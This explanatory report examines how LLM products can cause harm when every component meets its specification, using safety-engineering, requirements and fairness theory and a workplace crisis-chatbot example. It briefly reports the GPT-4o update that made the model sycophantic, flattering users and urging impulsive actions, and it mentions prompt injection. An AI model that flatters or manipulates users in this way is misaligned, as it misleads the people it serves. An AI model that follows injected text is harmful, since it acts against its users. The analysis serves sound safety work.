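# Harm from LLM products whose components each work as specified

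## Harm from a product whose parts all work as specified

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. People usually use one as part of a product, such as a customer service chatbot or a coding assistant. Other software in the product gives the model instructions and documents, screens its input and output, stores information about the user and acts on the results. The product can cause harm when one of these parts breaks, but also when every part works as specified and the parts interact badly. Safety engineers encountered such interactions long ago in spacecraft and chemical plants, and telephone engineers encountered them in ordinary features such as call forwarding.

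A *component* is any part that shapes what the product does. Its *specification* is the requirements people had written down or accepted for it before the harm occurred. A *fault* is a component's departure from its specification. An *interaction harm* is harm that comes from how components combine while each meets its specification.

### The parts, and who controls them

The model is the most visible component. The company offering the product usually adds a system prompt before the user's text, with instructions that the user may never see. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Filters block or alter text entering or leaving the model, memory carries details from one conversation to the next, and tools let the model search a database or send an email. People with a set role are components too, such as an employee who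 reviews conversations that a filter has flagged.

Several organisations usually run these parts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client company adds guardrails and its own knowledge base. The user then personalises the chatbot by using it. The *model developer* is the organisation that trains and supplies the model, and the *deployer* is the one that builds or offers a product on it. Both are *stakeholders*, as are the user and any third party the product affects, because each has a goal at stake.

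Model developers make much the same distinctions. Anthropic distinguishes three "principals" for its Claude models: itself, the operators who build on its service, and end users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a chain of command among OpenAI, developers ("deployers" in this report) and users, in which the instruction with higher authority should prevail when instructions conflict.

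The developer, the deployer and the user each control different parts of an LLM product. The developer sets the model's basic constraints. The deployer writes the system prompt, picks the documents and connects the filters. The user can change a few settings and type in the text box. Each of them can generally see only the parts it manages, as Neumann and Singh point out, and typically nobody sees them all. Publishing the model's weights helps only to a limited extent, because the software around the model can stay closed.

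OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, covers the model but not the rest of the product (memory, custom instructions, monitoring, and the enforcement of usage policies). OpenAI also acknowledges that when the model answers, it rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to the answer, or the safeguards outside the model. The model therefore writes its reply from a small part of the facts that determine whether the reply does harm.

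The number of components in a product depends on who is counting. An outside auditor sees a content moderation service as a single part, while its provider sees a model, filters that run after it, queues for human review and layers of customisation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of publicly available AI agents (products that carry out tasks with some independence), found the field hard to document and listed reliance on a few underlying models and fragmented accountability among the field's lasting features.

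### How the effects build up

Neumann and Singh use the term *cascade* for the process in which each component's effect changes what later components receive and do, so that effects accumulate. One component can amplify, dampen or cancel another's effect. On their account, harm arises when a cascade leaves a stakeholder's goal unmet or circumvents it.

They do not develop that last distinction, between unmet and circumvented goals. A goal is *unmet* if the product fails to achieve it although no step acts against it. A goal is *circumvented* if somebody had expressed it in a rule or safeguard that a later step removes, overrides or bypasses, intentionally or not.

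In an invented example, a customer asks a pharmacy chatbot how often to take a tablet, and the product finds the right leaflet and answers correctly. But nothing in the product was built to ask about her other medicines, one of which reacts badly with the tablet, so it fails to help her take the tablet safely. In a second version, the pharmacy's system prompt requires a warning about alcohol in every such answer. The model puts the warning in its last sentence, and a formatting step that limits replies to sixty words cuts it off, although both the model and the formatting step worked as specified. Fixing the first problem requires adding a step that asks about other medicines, while fixing the second requires preventing the existing formatting step from removing the warning.

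Neumann and Singh sort what components do to data or to the model's behaviour into five types of transformation:

- *Augmentative* transformations add information or capabilities. RAG is an example.
- *Behavioural* transformations change how the model processes information, as a system prompt does.
- *End-user contextual* transformations bring in material about the individual user, such as the history of earlier conversations.
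- *Restrictive* transformations remove or suppress part of an input or output. A safety filter does this.
- *Presentational* transformations change format or arrangement, for instance through a template that every reply must fit.

The list is provisional, and its makers say a full audit would also have to cover other effects, including those of access controls, caching and request routing. It is mostly useful for widening the search. Someone looking for the source of a harmful reply will check the safety filter early, but may never consider that a response template could affect safety.

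Several types of component may also affect the same sentence, such as a developer's constraint, a deployer's business rule and a user's preference. They can reinforce one another or conflict, and a component with higher authority can cancel what a lower one contributed. Some components run only under certain conditions, or run several times in a loop. An agent may pick its tools while it works, so the chain of components can differ from one request to the next. Neumann and Singh argue that as these interactions accumulate, the combined effect becomes hard to predict or to trace to any one part.

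An investigator can examine the cascade of changes by component or by stakeholder. The component view covers what each part received, changed and passed on. The stakeholder view covers which people and organisations could see and control each change. For example, a product might automatically append stored preferences to a user's question, and the deployer's instructions and the platform's rules might then act on it too. In the component view, this is a series of edits to a text. In the stakeholder view, up to three parties have shaped one reply, perhaps without any of them knowing what the others contributed, and a user who complains about it cannot tell whose edit mattered. An investigator needs the component view to find which change to undo and the stakeholder view to find who can undo it.

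This work is conceptual. Neumann and Singh support it with a short review of how others audit LLMs, but they don't measure any cascades. They offer a vocabulary and a hypothesis about where harm comes from, without estimating how often it arises that way.

### A remark about stress becomes a crisis report

Their main illustration is a mental health support chatbot that a company provides for its staff. It runs as follows.

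1. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed.
2. A company database retrieves the employee's recent messages, which concern project deadlines and late-night work sessions.
3. An outside AI service analyses whether this amounts to a mental health crisis, and returns a positive result.
4. A crisis intervention plan goes to the company server that hosts the chatbot.
5. The server passes the plan and the relevant context to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic response to the crisis.
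6. The response travels back to the employee. A passing expression of stress has become a high-priority workplace mental health case, with a formal report on file.

Neumann and Singh do not state what each component was required to do, or which of them filed the report, but plausible specifications are easy to supply. The database had to return recent and relevant messages, and the messages it returned were both. The server had to send the crisis plan whenever the outside service reported a crisis. The model had to write a suitable reply to the case it was given, which was a crisis.

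The outside service is the one component that may not have worked as specified. If its provider had promised to distinguish crises from ordinary strain without error, its positive result was a fault, and the harm is easier to explain. If its specification was to flag anything that might be a crisis and accept some false alarms, as one would expect of a screening tool, it worked as specified. Such a tool relies on someone to check the cases it flags, and nobody in this chain does. People disagree about what counts as a fault, and the answer can greatly affect who is blamed.

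The paper does not name the goals that the parties lost either. On a natural reading they are these:

| Stakeholder | Goal | Where the product defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| User | To mention a hard week and get some support, without a formal record at work | Retrieval turned one remark into part of a pattern; the report then made it permanent |
| Employer, as deployer | To help staff under strain, and to keep the crisis procedure for crises | The service's positive result set off the procedure with no further check |
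| Model developer | To have the model help the person in front of it | The crisis plan reached the model with the crisis already assumed |

The developer's goal in the last row is an inference from what such companies publish. OpenAI, for example, lists among its aims empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and keeping its licence to operate. The model in the story could write a reply that passes any test of writing quality and still fail the employee, who was not in a crisis.

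All three goals are unmet rather than circumvented, because no rule in the example states any of them. If the employer had promised that conversations with the chatbot would stay confidential, the report would have circumvented that promise, and the employee would have a much more definite complaint.

Neumann and Singh's chatbot is a hypothetical illustration. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real incident. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it markedly sycophantic. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes may have caused the sycophancy in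 combination, partly because they weakened the main signal that had been limiting it. They included a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The GPT-4o case is an imperfect match for the chatbot. The changes were all made to the training of one model inside one company, so nobody needed to see into another organisation. OpenAI's Model Spec also discourages sycophancy, so the finished model departed from its specification. Someone who treats GPT-4o as a single component will therefore call this a fault, while someone looking at the separate training changes will see an interaction. Both are right at their own level, so an investigator has to say which level they mean before calling anything a fault.

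### What safety engineers and telephone engineers already knew

The definition of interaction harm rests on a distinction Nancy Leveson drew in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The book separates *component failure accidents*, in which one or more parts fail, from *component interaction accidents*, which can happen without any part failing. In this usage, a part fails when it does not perform the function its requirements define. A part that meets its requirements has therefore not failed, even if they include behaviour that turns out to be undesirable in the larger system.

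Her standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal, and engineers expected it. The onboard software was required to shut down the descent engines once signals from the legs indicated a landing, so it shut them down while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), and the craft crashed. The software's requirements did not mention the noise, perhaps because nobody had intended the software to be running at that stage. Its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

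Leveson and Thomas also describe a case from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. A car parked on a moving ferry meets that condition, so the rental cars were all disabled during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Inspecting the device, the cars and the ferries would reveal no defect in any of them.

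Engineers usually treat failures as random events and guard against them with sturdier parts or spares. The design errors behind an interaction accident are not random, so a second anti-theft device in each car would not have helped on the ferry. Leveson therefore distinguishes reliability, the probability that something satisfies its requirements, from safety, the absence of unacceptable losses. Unreliable behavior can also preserve safety, as when operators have averted accidents by ignoring the procedure they were supposed to follow. Interaction accidents required a different method of analysis, and Leveson and Thomas teach one called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

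After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They also note that Perrow concentrated on failures that interact, whereas parts that work correctly can also combine unsafely.

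The closest analogue to the LLM case comes from the telephone network, where companies sold optional features that customers could switch on in any combination. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) gives an example in which Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's as the source, because Bob is responsible for this leg of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks the source, finds Bob's number, and lets the call through. Both features work as designed, yet Alice's call reaches Carol, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

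It may not always be wrong for such a call to go through. An earlier paper, *Secrets of call forwarding* (Zave 1995), considers a parent who blocks calls from the family phone to a certain number. A friend of the child forwards the friend's own phone to that number, and the child calls the friend. If the parent distrusts whoever answers at the blocked number, the call defeats the purpose of the block. If the parent only wanted to avoid a large bill, it doesn't, because the friend's parents will pay for the forwarded leg. Zave thought that responsible parents would want the call blocked. Studying the two features can't settle whether the call should go through, because that depends on why the parent blocked the number.

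Some interactions are helpful, and the line between good and bad ones is often subjective, as Zave also stresses. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) extends the telephone problem to products composed of several machine learning models. The problem is worse in these products because it is unclear whether anyone could write a full specification for such a model.

### A two-part test

Someone who faces a harm, or who imagines one before release, can put two questions to it.

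1. Did each component meet the specification it had beforehand?
2. Whose goal was defeated, and at which step?

In Carol's case, the answer to the first question is yes, because her blocking feature had to stop calls whose source was Alice's number and it received none. The answer to the second is that Carol's goal was defeated when the forwarding feature replaced the source. Since she had expressed that goal in a safeguard, this step circumvented the safeguard. The place to look for a fix is therefore the information that forwarding passes on. Checking the blocking feature more thoroughly by itself would not have helped.

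If the answer to the first question is "no", there was a fault. The second question still needs an answer, because a small fault often causes harm only through how later components handle it. The second question may have several answers for one event, as it did for the employee, the employer and the model developer, and it is better to record each answer with its own step than to look for a single cause.

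The word "beforehand" in the first question guards against hindsight. After the Mars Polar Lander crashed, anyone could see that the software should have ignored signals from the unfolding legs. If investigators added that requirement to the specification after the crash, they would have to count the software as faulty. By the same reasoning, they would count some component as faulty in every other interaction harm, and no cases would be left in the category.

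The opposite mistake is to pass a component because nobody required anything of it. *Engineering a Safer World* observes that if people neither specified nor assumed any requirements, any behaviour is acceptable, so there can be no failure. The accurate entry for such a component under the first question is "no specification", with the name of whoever put it into the product without one.

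## Why passing every component test does not show that the product is safe

A component test checks whether a component meets its specification, but users and deployers care about what happens to people once the product is running. A passed test is evidence that their goals are met only when combined with an argument that meeting the specification achieves those goals. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must achieve before programmers build it, set out the form of that argument in the 1990s.

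### From specifications to a goal

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three statements. The requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. The specification S is a condition that the machine must satisfy at the points where it touches the world, such as switches and sensors. The environment assertion E describes what holds in the world regardless of the machine. The machine is adequate if

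E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore brings the car to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the owner installs a heavier car that travels 14 inches after the motor stops, the controller still meets its specification and passes all its tests, but passengers step out almost six inches above the floor.

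Zave and Jackson developed this framework further in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). A version with room for several components comes from van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*:

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

SPEC contains the specifications, which for an LLM product would include what the developer requires of the model and what the deployer requires of the filters and the retrieval step. ASM contains assumptions about people and devices, and DOM contains properties of the world, such as physical laws. The statements must be consistent with one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. If every component passes a perfect test, the tests establish SPEC, but they do not establish ASM or DOM or show that the requirement follows from all three.

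The argument fails if an assumption is false. Van Lamsweerde suggests that this may have happened when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The goal was for reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, to be available whenever the aircraft was moving along the runway. The software was required to enable reverse thrust when the wheels were turning, on the assumption that the wheels of a moving aircraft turn. But an aircraft can aquaplane on a wet runway, moving without its wheels turning. The software can then meet its specification without enabling reverse thrust.

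One component can also make another's assumption false. Van Lamsweerde describes a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the controller may release the brake when the driver doesn't want to move. The controller and the air conditioner would each pass their tests, and an engineer could easily leave air conditioning out of the analysis because it seems unrelated to brakes. The pharmacy chatbot with the missing alcohol warning failed in the same way. Its deployer had assumed that customers would see everything the model wrote, and the sixty-word limit made that false.

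### Obstacles, and how many of them anyone can list

The conditions that break such an argument have a formal definition. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, call a condition O an *obstacle* to a goal G if it satisfies two clauses:

1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G. Given the known properties of the domain, O implies that the goal fails.
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false. O does not contradict those properties, so it could really occur.

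The second clause excludes situations that cannot happen. If an alarm must sound when pressure drops in a running device, a drop while the device is both running and starting up is not an obstacle, because the device is never in both states at once.

For the landing aircraft, the two engineers list three obstacles to the assumption about the wheels: the wheels are not out, something blocks them, or the aircraft is aquaplaning. A set of obstacles is complete if the absence of all of them, together with what is known about the domain (Dom), guarantees the goal (G): {¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. These three are complete if it is known that a moving aircraft's wheels always turn when they are out and unblocked and the aircraft is not aquaplaning. Completeness therefore depends on what people know about the domain, and a team that had never heard of aquaplaning could have ruled out the other two obstacles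 and believed that it had finished.

LLM products add a difficulty because their components rarely satisfy a condition every time. Their specifications are more likely to require a certain result in at least some percentage of cases, and a percentage that sounds safe can still be far from the goal. Van Lamsweerde observes that arguments from specification to goal become much more complicated for such requirements, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

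### A detector that meets its specification while most of its alarms are false

Neumann and Singh describe a workplace chatbot that uses an outside service to test whether a message indicates a mental health crisis. A positive result leads to a formal report. They give no figures, so the figures here are invented.

Employees send 10,000 messages, of which 1% come from people in crisis. The service's specification requires 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the messages from people in crisis, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves 95% of the other messages alone. It achieves exactly that:

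| | From people in crisis | From everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If the product files a report for every flagged message, 495 of the 590 reports (84%) concern someone who is not in crisis. Yet the service has classified 9,500 of the 10,000 messages correctly, as its provider promised.

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 99 times as many messages that can produce them. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share *p* of messages from people in crisis, the share of reports that are wrong is

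(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) + *s p*]

A component test fixes *s* and *c*. The share *p* is a fact about the workforce, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of messages from people in crisis | True alarms per 10,000 messages | False alarms per 10,000 messages | Share of reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
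| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 98% |

A provider that tested the service on equal numbers of crisis and ordinary messages would get the result in the first row, and could truthfully tell the employer that only one alarm in twenty was false. If 1% of messages were crisis messages, the service would need a specificity of about 99% for half its alarms to be correct, and almost 99.9% for nine in ten to be correct.

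An employee who is never in crisis and writes twenty messages a year has a 64% chance of being reported at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because an employee who writes gloomily might be reported repeatedly while a more cheerful colleague never is.

In this product, the retrieval step also adds earlier messages about deadlines and late nights to the text the service analyses. If the provider measured specificity on single messages, its promise does not cover this longer input. If specificity on the longer input dropped to 90%, the product would file 990 false reports, or 91% of all its reports, and the provider could still truthfully say that the service met its specification.

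Engineers can write such conditions into a contract, in which a component guarantees something if its input satisfies an assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts for LLM agents that bound the probability of satisfying a guarantee, instead of proving that it always holds. A contract for the crisis service would show that the provider had promised nothing about messages with added context. It would not by itself reduce the 84%, which arises even when the service works as promised. Meeting the service's specification achieves the employer's goal only on the assumption that a flagged message comes from a person in crisis, which is usually false when crises are this rare.

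### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that, for one form of harm, no test of each component alone, however strict, is enough in general to show that the whole system is safe. The paper represents a system as a set of capabilities, with rules for combining them. The rule {u₁, u₂} → f means that a system with both u₁ and u₂ also acquires f. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains no capability that has been declared forbidden.

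By the theorem, two sets of capabilities can each be safe although their union is not. The proof is a single example with three capabilities:

1. Let f be forbidden, and let {u₁, u₂} → f be the only rule.
2. Agent A has only u₁. The rule also needs u₂, so cl(A) = {u₁}, and A is safe.
3. Agent B has only u₂. The rule also needs u₁, so cl(B) = {u₂}, and B is safe.
4. Together they have u₁ and u₂. The rule applies, the closure becomes {u₁, u₂, f}, and the pair is unsafe.

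Suppose component A can read the staff's medical notes and component B can send email outside the company. The product must not be able to disclose medical notes to outsiders. A cannot send anything and B has nothing confidential to send, so no test of either one alone could reveal that the two together can do this.

The example depends on a rule that needs both capabilities. If every rule needed only one, a single agent could reach anything the agents could reach together, because each chain of rules would start from one capability. Rules that need two capabilities do occur in LLM products. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Anthropic on prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions that the model follows. This attack can do more damage when a product combines untrusted text with tools that have special privileges.

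One counterexample is enough to show that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but it does not show that any particular product is unsafe. Spera does not claim that the mathematics is new, and notes that logicians knew the same structure in the 1970s and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. Spera also argues that better component design cannot fix the failure, but this is true only while the rules stay fixed. An email tool that rejected medical text, for instance, would remove the rule in the example.

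The theorem also does not rule out checking the combination. Spera shows that once someone has listed the smallest dangerous combinations, a program can quickly check a new group of agents against the list. The list is hard to compute in general, and compiling it requires a full set of rules and forbidden capabilities. A missing rule would have the same effect as the missing knowledge about aquaplaning.

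The model also leaves out much of what happens in a real product. It assumes that capabilities only accumulate, so removing one can never make a safe system unsafe, but removing a chatbot's safety filter can do exactly that. It doesn't easily account for the 495 false reports either, because the product was meant to file reports.

Spera offers only indirect evidence of how often the dangerous structure occurs. In 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks for tool-using models, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more earlier capabilities together (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). Most of these steps are presumably harmless, like Spera's own example of a travel itinerary that requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking, so the figure is not a rate of harm. In one benchmark, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and annotators checked a tenth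 of the sample. Results from two more benchmarks were still pending. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so independent replication would be especially useful.

It can be impossible in principle to verify that even a single agent is safe. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict in every case whether an agent that couples a language model with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, such an algorithm does exist, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves all large cases in a feasible time. They too find that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely in a group. These results concern the worst case, so an engineer may still be able to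 prove that a particular simple, restricted product is safe.

### Fair decisions that combine unfairly

A product can also defeat a goal without any component coming near a forbidden act, and fairness provides a case with an exact definition. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from *individual fairness*, by which people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances. If *p* is the probability of a favourable decision, the condition for any two people *u* and *v* is

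|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ D(*u*, *v*)

where D measures how far the two differ in respects that matter for the task. If they don't differ at all, their chances must be equal.

The main example is a website with room for one advertisement. The numbers here are invented. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer has a 0.5 probability of bidding to show each of them its advertisement, which is fair. A seller of household goods bids for Ana with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1. Ana is much more likely to buy, so D for this task is at least 0.5, and the seller is fair too. The seller bids more money than the employer and wins whenever both bid.

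Ana now sees the job advertisement only if the seller does not bid and the employer does, a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. For Ben, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Their chances of seeing the advertisement differ by 25 percentage points although they are equally qualified, even though the employer treated them identically and the seller had a relevant reason to bid differently for each.

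In general, if the employer bids for both people with probability *p′*, the gap is *p′* times the difference between the seller's two probabilities. The gap is zero only if the employer never bids or the seller treats the two people alike. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, some pair of individually fair classifiers will be unfair when combined, whatever rule decides which one wins. They also cite empirical evidence that advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups.

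A difference that is acceptable in each of several decisions can grow when the decisions are combined. Suppose five colleges decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of admitting one applicant and a 10% chance of admitting another. If the largest fair difference between these two applicants is ten percentage points, every college complies. But the chance of at least one offer is 67% for the first applicant and 41% for the second, a gap of 26 points. If applicants care about getting an offer from any college, testing each college separately measures the wrong outcome. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) mentions a related problem with feedback loops, where an early decision, such as where to send police officers, influences later outcomes.

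A system can also be fair even when its components fail a fairness test. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good applicants. One reviewer approves Ana with probability 0.7 and Ben with probability 0.3, while a second does the reverse. Each reviewer is unfair, but a system that picks the reviewer by tossing a coin gives both applicants a 0.5 chance of approval. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot safely support either a positive or a negative verdict on the system's fairness.

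Their remedy for the advertisements leaves both advertisers unchanged. The website first chooses one advertiser at random, then checks whether that advertiser wants to bid. If both advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. The website loses business, however, because the space it shows to Ben now stays empty 70% of the time instead of 45%.

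### Whether some component is always at fault

One could object that these examples use too lenient a standard for working properly, because a controller that releases the handbrake when the driver wanted cool air is a bad controller. If every component that helps cause harm is faulty by definition, there are no interaction harms, and better components are enough to prevent harm.

But under this definition, the handbrake controller would become faulty when the owner had air conditioning installed, although nothing in the controller had changed. The air conditioner would be faulty too, since it also helped to cause the release. And because the supposed fault appears only when the two are together, a test of either component alone would still miss it, so changing the meaning of "fault" doesn't solve the engineer's problem.

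Jackson accepts in his paper that the result can be disastrous even when the hardware performs correctly and the software satisfies its specification. He attributes such failures to errors in requirements engineering, in which people misidentified the true requirements, expressed them unclearly, or reasoned from false assumptions about the world. On this view, "interaction harm" is only another name for the consequences of a bad specification.

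Much of this is right. The aircraft, handbrake and chatbot cases each involved a false assumption, and an ordinary analysis could have exposed it in at least the last two. But "bad specification" can mean that people overlooked something they could have known, or merely that they know more now. Under Van Lamsweerde and Letier's definition, a specification's completeness depends on what is known at the time, because engineers can derive obstacles only from properties of the world that they already know. Once an accident has taught them another property, the old specification is incomplete in a way that nobody could have identified before. The two-part test separates the two meanings by requiring that components be judged by the specification they had before the accident.

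It is also hard to call a specification bad by itself. A requirement of 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity may be sensible for a service whose alarms go to a nurse but reckless for one whose alarms turn into formal reports, and the provider may not know which kind of customer it has. The problem is the fit between the specification and the rest of the product, which is what the term "interaction harm" describes. Such misfits are likely to be common in products that use machine learning. In a survey of systems engineering for AI, *The Systems Engineering Approach in Times of Large Language Models*, Cabrera, Schooling and colleagues (2024) report that the goals of machine learning models, such as accuracy, are distant from the requirements of the social and technical systems around them.

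The objection is partly right, because whether an event counts as an interaction harm depends on how people wrote the specifications, and they may have had reasons to write them one way or another. The more a provider promises, the more often it will be at fault, and a provider that promises almost nothing will almost never be. The category gives investigators a reason to examine the assumptions that connect the components, but it is a poor guide to blame. In the chatbot's case, the employer could have seen the problem before the first report went out by estimating how rare crises were and doing a few lines of arithmetic.

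## Finding the hazards before release

A deployer that wants to find interaction harms before release has to study how the components work together. It can do this on paper using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach. The analyst states what must not happen, diagrams who controls what, lists the ways each control action could be unsafe, and works out why each might occur. A team can begin before any software exists and return to an earlier step whenever a later one turns up something new.

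The entries below are illustrations based on Neumann and Singh's description of the workplace chatbot that turned an employee's remark about feeling overwhelmed into a formal crisis report.

### Losses, hazards and safety requirements

A *loss* is any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. To find the losses, the analyst lists the stakeholders, asks what each of them values, and turns each value into its loss. The employee who had a hard week is one stakeholder and the employer is another. An employee who really is in crisis is a third, with quite different interests from the first. Three losses will do for the example:

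- L1: An employee in crisis comes to serious harm.
- L2: An employee loses privacy or standing at work.
- L3: Staff stop trusting the support service.

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, but a wind blowing towards the city is not, because the plant's engineers cannot control the wind. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a *safety requirement*, a condition the whole product must satisfy to prevent that hazard.

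| Hazard | Losses | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| H1: A formal crisis record exists about an employee who is not in crisis | L2, L3 | No such record may exist. If one does, the company must find and delete it before anyone acts on it |
| H2: An employee in crisis has written to the chatbot, and no person has responded within ten minutes | L1, L3 | A person must respond within ten minutes |
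| H3: Someone with no part in helping an employee can read what the employee told the chatbot | L2, L3 | Only people who are helping the employee may be able to read it |

Some plausible entries do not belong in the first column. "The crisis service gives a false alarm" describes one component, so it is a possible cause of H1, and an analyst who recorded it as the hazard would probably examine only that service. "The chatbot responds unsafely" does not define "unsafe". "An employee tells the chatbot about stress" could lead to any of the three losses, but it is what the company built the product for. The requirements should also leave the solution open at this stage. If the first one specified that a nurse must review every alarm, nobody would consider asking the employee instead.

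Reducing either H1 or H2 tends to increase the other, because a product that reports more people misses fewer crises but files more false reports. Neumann and Singh's *Caught in the Cascade*, an earlier paper with a version of the same example, says that escalating such a case may be appropriate and even desirable. An analyst who had listed only the first employee's losses would probably recommend removing the crisis check. With both hazards on the list, the stakeholders have to rank the losses and decide how many false reports they will accept for each crisis caught.

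### The control structure

In the second step the analyst draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what has authority over what. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation, and those with more authority are placed higher. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. Each controller has a rule for choosing its actions and a *process model*, the information about the current situation that the rule uses. A human controller's process model is what that person believes about the situation.

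The story of the chatbot follows the order in which data moved, so the analyst has to redraw the system to show which parts control which. The employer's product team is at the top, because it chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the rule for opening a crisis case. The company server is next, and it applies the rule, opens cases and passes the crisis plan to the model, which writes to the employee. The database and the outside crisis service supply the server with information.

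The outside service should not be placed above the server just because its positive result triggers the whole procedure. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from the ability to trigger a response. For example, a temperature reading can cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the sensor doesn't control the fan. They add that confusing the two usually does little harm to the analysis, because the fourth step covers wrong or missing information anyway.

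The diagram also shows what feedback is missing, so a team could find these gaps before considering any failures. For each controller, the analyst works out what information it needs to carry out its responsibility and checks whether that information reaches it. The server has to open cases for employees in crisis and nobody else, so it needs information about who is in crisis. Its only source is the outside service's result. The employee has no way to reply that they are fine, no counsellor gives an opinion, and the product team never learns how many cases were opened by mistake.

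An arrow in the diagram means that one party can send another an instruction, whether or not the recipient follows it. This convention suits LLM products because a model may fail to follow part of its system prompt.

### Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas sort these actions into four types, which they describe as provably complete. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a six-entry checklist that covers the same types. The table applies the checklist to one control action, opening a crisis case and keeping it open, which the server performs.

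| The action is | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The server opens no case when an employee in crisis writes | H2 |
| Incorrect | The server opens a case on an employee who is not in crisis | H1 |
| Mistimed | The server opens the case an hour after an employee in crisis has written | H2 |
| Out of order | The server opens a case before it reads the employee's next message, which explains that the remark was a joke | H1 |
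| Too long | The server keeps the case open after the employee has recovered | H1 |
| Stopped early | The server closes the case while the employee is still in crisis | H2 |

The "incorrect" row can hold several entries. For example, a server might open a case with too high or too low a priority, or on the wrong employee. The last two rows don't apply to a command with no duration, such as sending a single email.

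Each entry describes the employee's actual condition and leaves out the information the server received about it. If the analyst had written that the server opens a case "when the outside service returns a false positive", the entry would have included one cause, and the analyst might never have looked for others, such as a database that fetched a colleague's messages. Leveson and Thomas list including a cause in the entry among the common mistakes.

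Under STPA, analysts should also keep an entry even if a safeguard already exists, because the method considers the worst case. For example, the second row stays in the table even if the employer's human resources department reads every report, since the department might be short of staff or might assume that the software had already checked. Analysts then examine the human check as well.

Negating any entry gives a requirement on a particular controller. The second row becomes "The server must not open a case on an employee who is not in crisis." This resembles the requirement for H1, but it applies specifically to the server, and the control structure has already shown that the server lacks the information to comply.

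### Loss scenarios

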